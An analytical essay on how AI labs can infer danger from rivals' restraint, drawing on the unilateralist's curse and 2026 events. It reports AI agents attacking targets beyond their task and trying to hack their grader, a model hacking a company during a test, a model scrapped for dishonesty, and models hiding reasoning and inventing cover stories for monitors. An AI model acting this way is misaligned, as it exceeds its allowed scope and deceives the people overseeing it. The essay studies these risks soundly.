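*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to take other people's caution seriously even when one trusts one's own judgment. It considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each member's estimate of the step's value contains some error. If the step is harmful, a single member who thinks it is beneficial is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who released some in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

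In their model, each member's estimate is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1. A lab will wrongly think the release is beneficial if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one lab releases is 29 percent with two labs, about 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five. None of these labs is greedy, so a lab that releases what others withhold may care as much about safety as they do and be mistaken.

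The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders therefore bid below their own estimates. A lab can make a similar adjustment by assuming that it is the most optimistic, because its decision matters only if nobody else releases. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if true values are themselves spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, each of two labs should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

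*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses a simpler model that shows how much others' opinions can matter. Suppose a release is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and each lab's private tests give the right answer with probability p. If one of n labs gets the answer "safe" and all the others get "harmful", the chance that the release is safe is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻²)

With p at 0.75, a lab whose tests suggest that the release is safe should be 75 percent confident that it is, if it doesn't know its rivals' results. If it learns that two rivals got the opposite result, its confidence should fall to 25 percent, and if four did, to less than 4 percent.

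But a lab usually sees only that its rivals are holding back, and they may be doing so for business reasons. The table shows how this affects a lab whose own tests suggest safety while its two rivals hold back. It assumes that a rival with no business reason to wait acts on its own test results.

| Chance that each rival would hold back for business reasons alone | How many times more probable its restraint is if the release is harmful | Chance that the release is safe |
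|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 60% |
| 100% | 1 | 75% |

In the bottom row, the lab has no reason to doubt its own tests, but in the top row it should drop its plan to release. The tests of motive are therefore also useful to a competitor that doesn't care whether other labs are virtuous.

Rivals may also be holding back because they defer to one another. If every lab assumes that the others know of a danger, none of them releases, and their restraint doesn't reveal what their tests found. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates what such labs would do if each took this deference into account. With 15 labs and tests that are right 75 percent of the time, a lab with a favorable result would release only about 15 percent of the time, so a lab's restraint would be weak evidence that its result was unfavorable. The first lab's decision to hold back is better evidence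 of danger than the decisions of the labs that followed it.

The model also assumes that a step has the same value whichever lab takes it. This is roughly true when the risk is misuse by criminals, but less true when a lab fears its own AI's behavior. For example, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty, Anthropic learned little about whether Claude was honest.

The least worried lab can also prevent a joint slowdown by refusing to take part. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because one member with a low enough opinion of the plan can block it.

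Critics answer that people who act alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with his access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people used to be so deferential that some recklessness did them good. AI labs compete to release first, so too much deference is hardly their problem. The critics' objection is stronger for the labs' employees, who have good reasons to keep quiet.

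### Caring a lot or expecting a lot

A rival wants to know how much harm a lab expects. Even when the lab's motive is clear, its restraint shows only that w·h is greater than N, where w is the weight it gives to harm to others, h is the harm it expects, and N is its net loss from holding back.

Suppose N is $20 million. A lab with a w of 1 holds back only if it expects more than $20 million of harm. A lab with a w of 4 holds back if it expects more than $5 million. The commercial lab from the earlier example, with a w of 0.05, would have to expect more than $400 million.

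Restraint by a very cautious lab is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same restraint by a lab that is reluctant to hold back. This is awkward for Anthropic, because the better it proves that it cares about safety, the less its pauses should alarm others. A release by a cautious lab, however, is stronger evidence of safety. If the lab with a w of 4 releases a model, it expects less than $5 million of harm, whereas a release by the commercial lab shows only that it expects less than $400 million.

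When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. If OpenAI is more reluctant to slow down than Anthropic, as many people believe, its slowdown should have worried rivals more than a similar one by Anthropic.

But a reluctant lab's restraint is also harder to trust. Suppose a rival sees the commercial lab hold back. The rival thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the model would do more than $400 million of harm, and a 20 percent chance that holding back is profitable because of some saving the rival has overlooked. The saving is then about ten times as likely as the harm to explain the lab's restraint. A rival can learn most from a lab that cares moderately about others and holds back at a cost that outsiders can estimate.

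A lab can make its estimate of the danger easier to infer by stating in advance what would cause it to hold back. OpenAI had defined its "Critical" threshold for hacking more than a year before it warned that Astra might meet it. Anyone could look up the definition and see roughly what OpenAI thought Astra might be able to do, without knowing how much OpenAI cared about the danger. OpenAI had published no comparable definition of the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

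The word "might" weakens this evidence. A lab that takes precautions because it can't rule something out is partly revealing how much doubt it will tolerate, which depends on w. Rivals learned more about the model from OpenAI's later decision to rate Astra "Critical" outright. But that rating is based on a threshold for what a model can do, so it isn't an estimate of harm, which also depends on the safeguards and on who gets access.

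Published test results are more useful still, because a rival can combine them with its own values and no longer needs to guess the lab's motives. Suppose the results lead a rival to estimate a 2 percent chance that a release would allow an attack costing $1 billion. The expected harm is $20 million. A rival with a w of 0.5 would value avoiding that harm at $10 million, and could compare this with its own cost of holding back.

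Sharing results also helps with the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it as a first defense, but warn that people often still disagree after seeing the same facts. A group can then agree to abide by a majority vote, which does nearly as well as perfect knowledge in their five-member model. Biologists took another approach in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

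### When several labs worry at once

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that the heads of rival companies responded within a day. Altman promised to let in independent evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. The four competitors appeared to have reached the same conclusion independently.

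However, they shared much of their evidence. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, and one was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI and two outside research firms had all published technical reports on the incident on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Anyone who followed the subject could read them in the weeks before Amodei's essay. If the reports made the agents look more dangerous than they were, their readers would all have made the same mistake.

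Statisticians have a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions. If n estimates are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent estimates. With r at 0.5, four labs are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred labs are worth slightly less than two.

Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, if r is 0.5, the chance that at least one of four labs wrongly releases falls from about 50 to about 37 percent, because the most optimistic lab's estimate is closer to the others'. But the others' caution becomes a less useful check on that lab's judgment.

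The labs did have some evidence of their own. MacRumors (2026) noted that Anthropic had found Claude doing something similar, and that Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's came about a week apart, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), so OpenAI's may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's finding was still new evidence that the Hugging Face attack was due to something the companies have in common, such as how they train agents or how poorly they isolate their tests, rather than to carelessness peculiar to OpenAI.

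Amodei's other reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. Each lab can observe this separately in its own research. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) reported the view of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe. Pachocki's essay came out six days before Amodei's, so he can't have been following Amodei. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman had also raised the possibility of slowing down, in late July. Musk's three words add almost no evidence, because they came after Amodei's essay and didn't indicate what xAI had seen in its own models.

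These leaders also risked little by agreeing. Nobody knew whether antitrust law would let competitors slow down together, and President Trump said the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that wouldn't happen. An executive who expects the government to prevent a joint slowdown can support one without expecting to have to slow down. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was more specific, but it was about how outsiders would check OpenAI, and he could have made it whether he thought the danger was large or moderate.

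That September, a rival would have estimated the danger better by counting the observations rather than the people. There were roughly two observations: agents attacking real systems and AI accelerating its own development. Each had some confirmation from more than one lab.

### Whose estimate it is

A company's decision reflects the beliefs of whoever had the power to make it, and other people in the company may disagree. Mink pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki's essay came only days after OpenAI launched Astra with confident claims about its alignment. The essay and the launch are compatible, since Pachocki could have thought Astra was safe enough but its successors might not be. But someone who saw only the launch would have thought OpenAI was less worried than its chief scientist.

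What a lab's decision shows about its estimate of the risk also depends on how the lab decides. Suppose releasing a model would be beneficial, but each of five managers independently has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If any of them can block the release, the lab will withhold the model 58 percent of the time. If a majority decides, it will do so only 3 percent of the time. A lab where every manager has a veto may therefore withhold a model because one manager is nervous, but it will release a model only if all five think it is safe.

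Staff statements can show what other people inside a lab believe. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that there was "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development.

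The signers sacrificed little. They wanted the option of slowing down later and didn't ask their employers to give up anything yet. Most of them also had little to fear from their managers, because Amodei, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed too. The 1,171 signatures are far from 1,171 independent opinions, since colleagues see the same test results and discuss them. An outsider would also want to know how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

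The signatories' personal comments are more informative. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what models can do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. It could do that even though the signatories gave up little by signing. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a lab that would wait if others did needs to know that the others feel the same way, and employees at several companies have now said publicly that they do.

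Jacob Coxon's warning cost him more. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that he left after four months there, two months before he would have received any Anthropic stock. Researchers who had left other labs over safety had worked there for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon kept his OpenAI equity, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so he may have gained something from the attention. But if he had wanted only money and fame, he could have waited two months to resign and received the Anthropic stock as well.

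That makes Coxon's sincerity fairly clear, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. Anthropic can replace one researcher, so his leaving barely reduced the harm he feared. His resignation mostly shows that he didn't want to take part. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was predicting that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so, so his warning contains less inside information than it might seem.

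*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there and couldn't have been sure how Amodei would react. A few days later, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic's alignment lead put the risk of extinction this decade above 10 percent, and concludes that the disagreement had never been about the facts. That is nearly right, because all three thought the danger was serious, even though Coxon quit, Hubinger stayed to work on safety, and Amodei kept building. But they may have disagreed about whether someone can do more to reduce the risk from inside a leading lab, which is a factual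 question.

In the November report on the two labs' unreleased models, Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful ones. The sources said these models were hard to contain even in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or made up cover stories for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

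Sources who speak anonymously do better on the publicity test than any executive. They get no credit, and may lose their jobs if their employers identify them. But they also lose nothing if they are wrong. Many employees own shares, and a rumor that their company has a model too powerful to release could raise the shares' value. The news report came out within days of Anthropic's stock market listing. Employees who weren't worried also had less reason to talk to a reporter, so two dozen alarmed sources don't show what most staff think.

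An employee has less to gain from a false warning than a chief executive does. Amodei's warnings can affect regulation, recruitment and what investors think of Anthropic's technology, and an engineer would gain little, if anything, from any of these. Staff are therefore somewhat more believable when they describe the danger. But they can't hold back a model to show that they would make sacrifices to avoid that danger, and few give up anything comparable to Coxon's shares.

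Many people joined Anthropic because they were already worried about AI, so their alarm is weaker evidence of danger than the same alarm from employees at a company that attracts optimists. A rival would learn more from ten engineers at different labs who each described a separate test that went wrong than from another thousand signatures on a shared statement.
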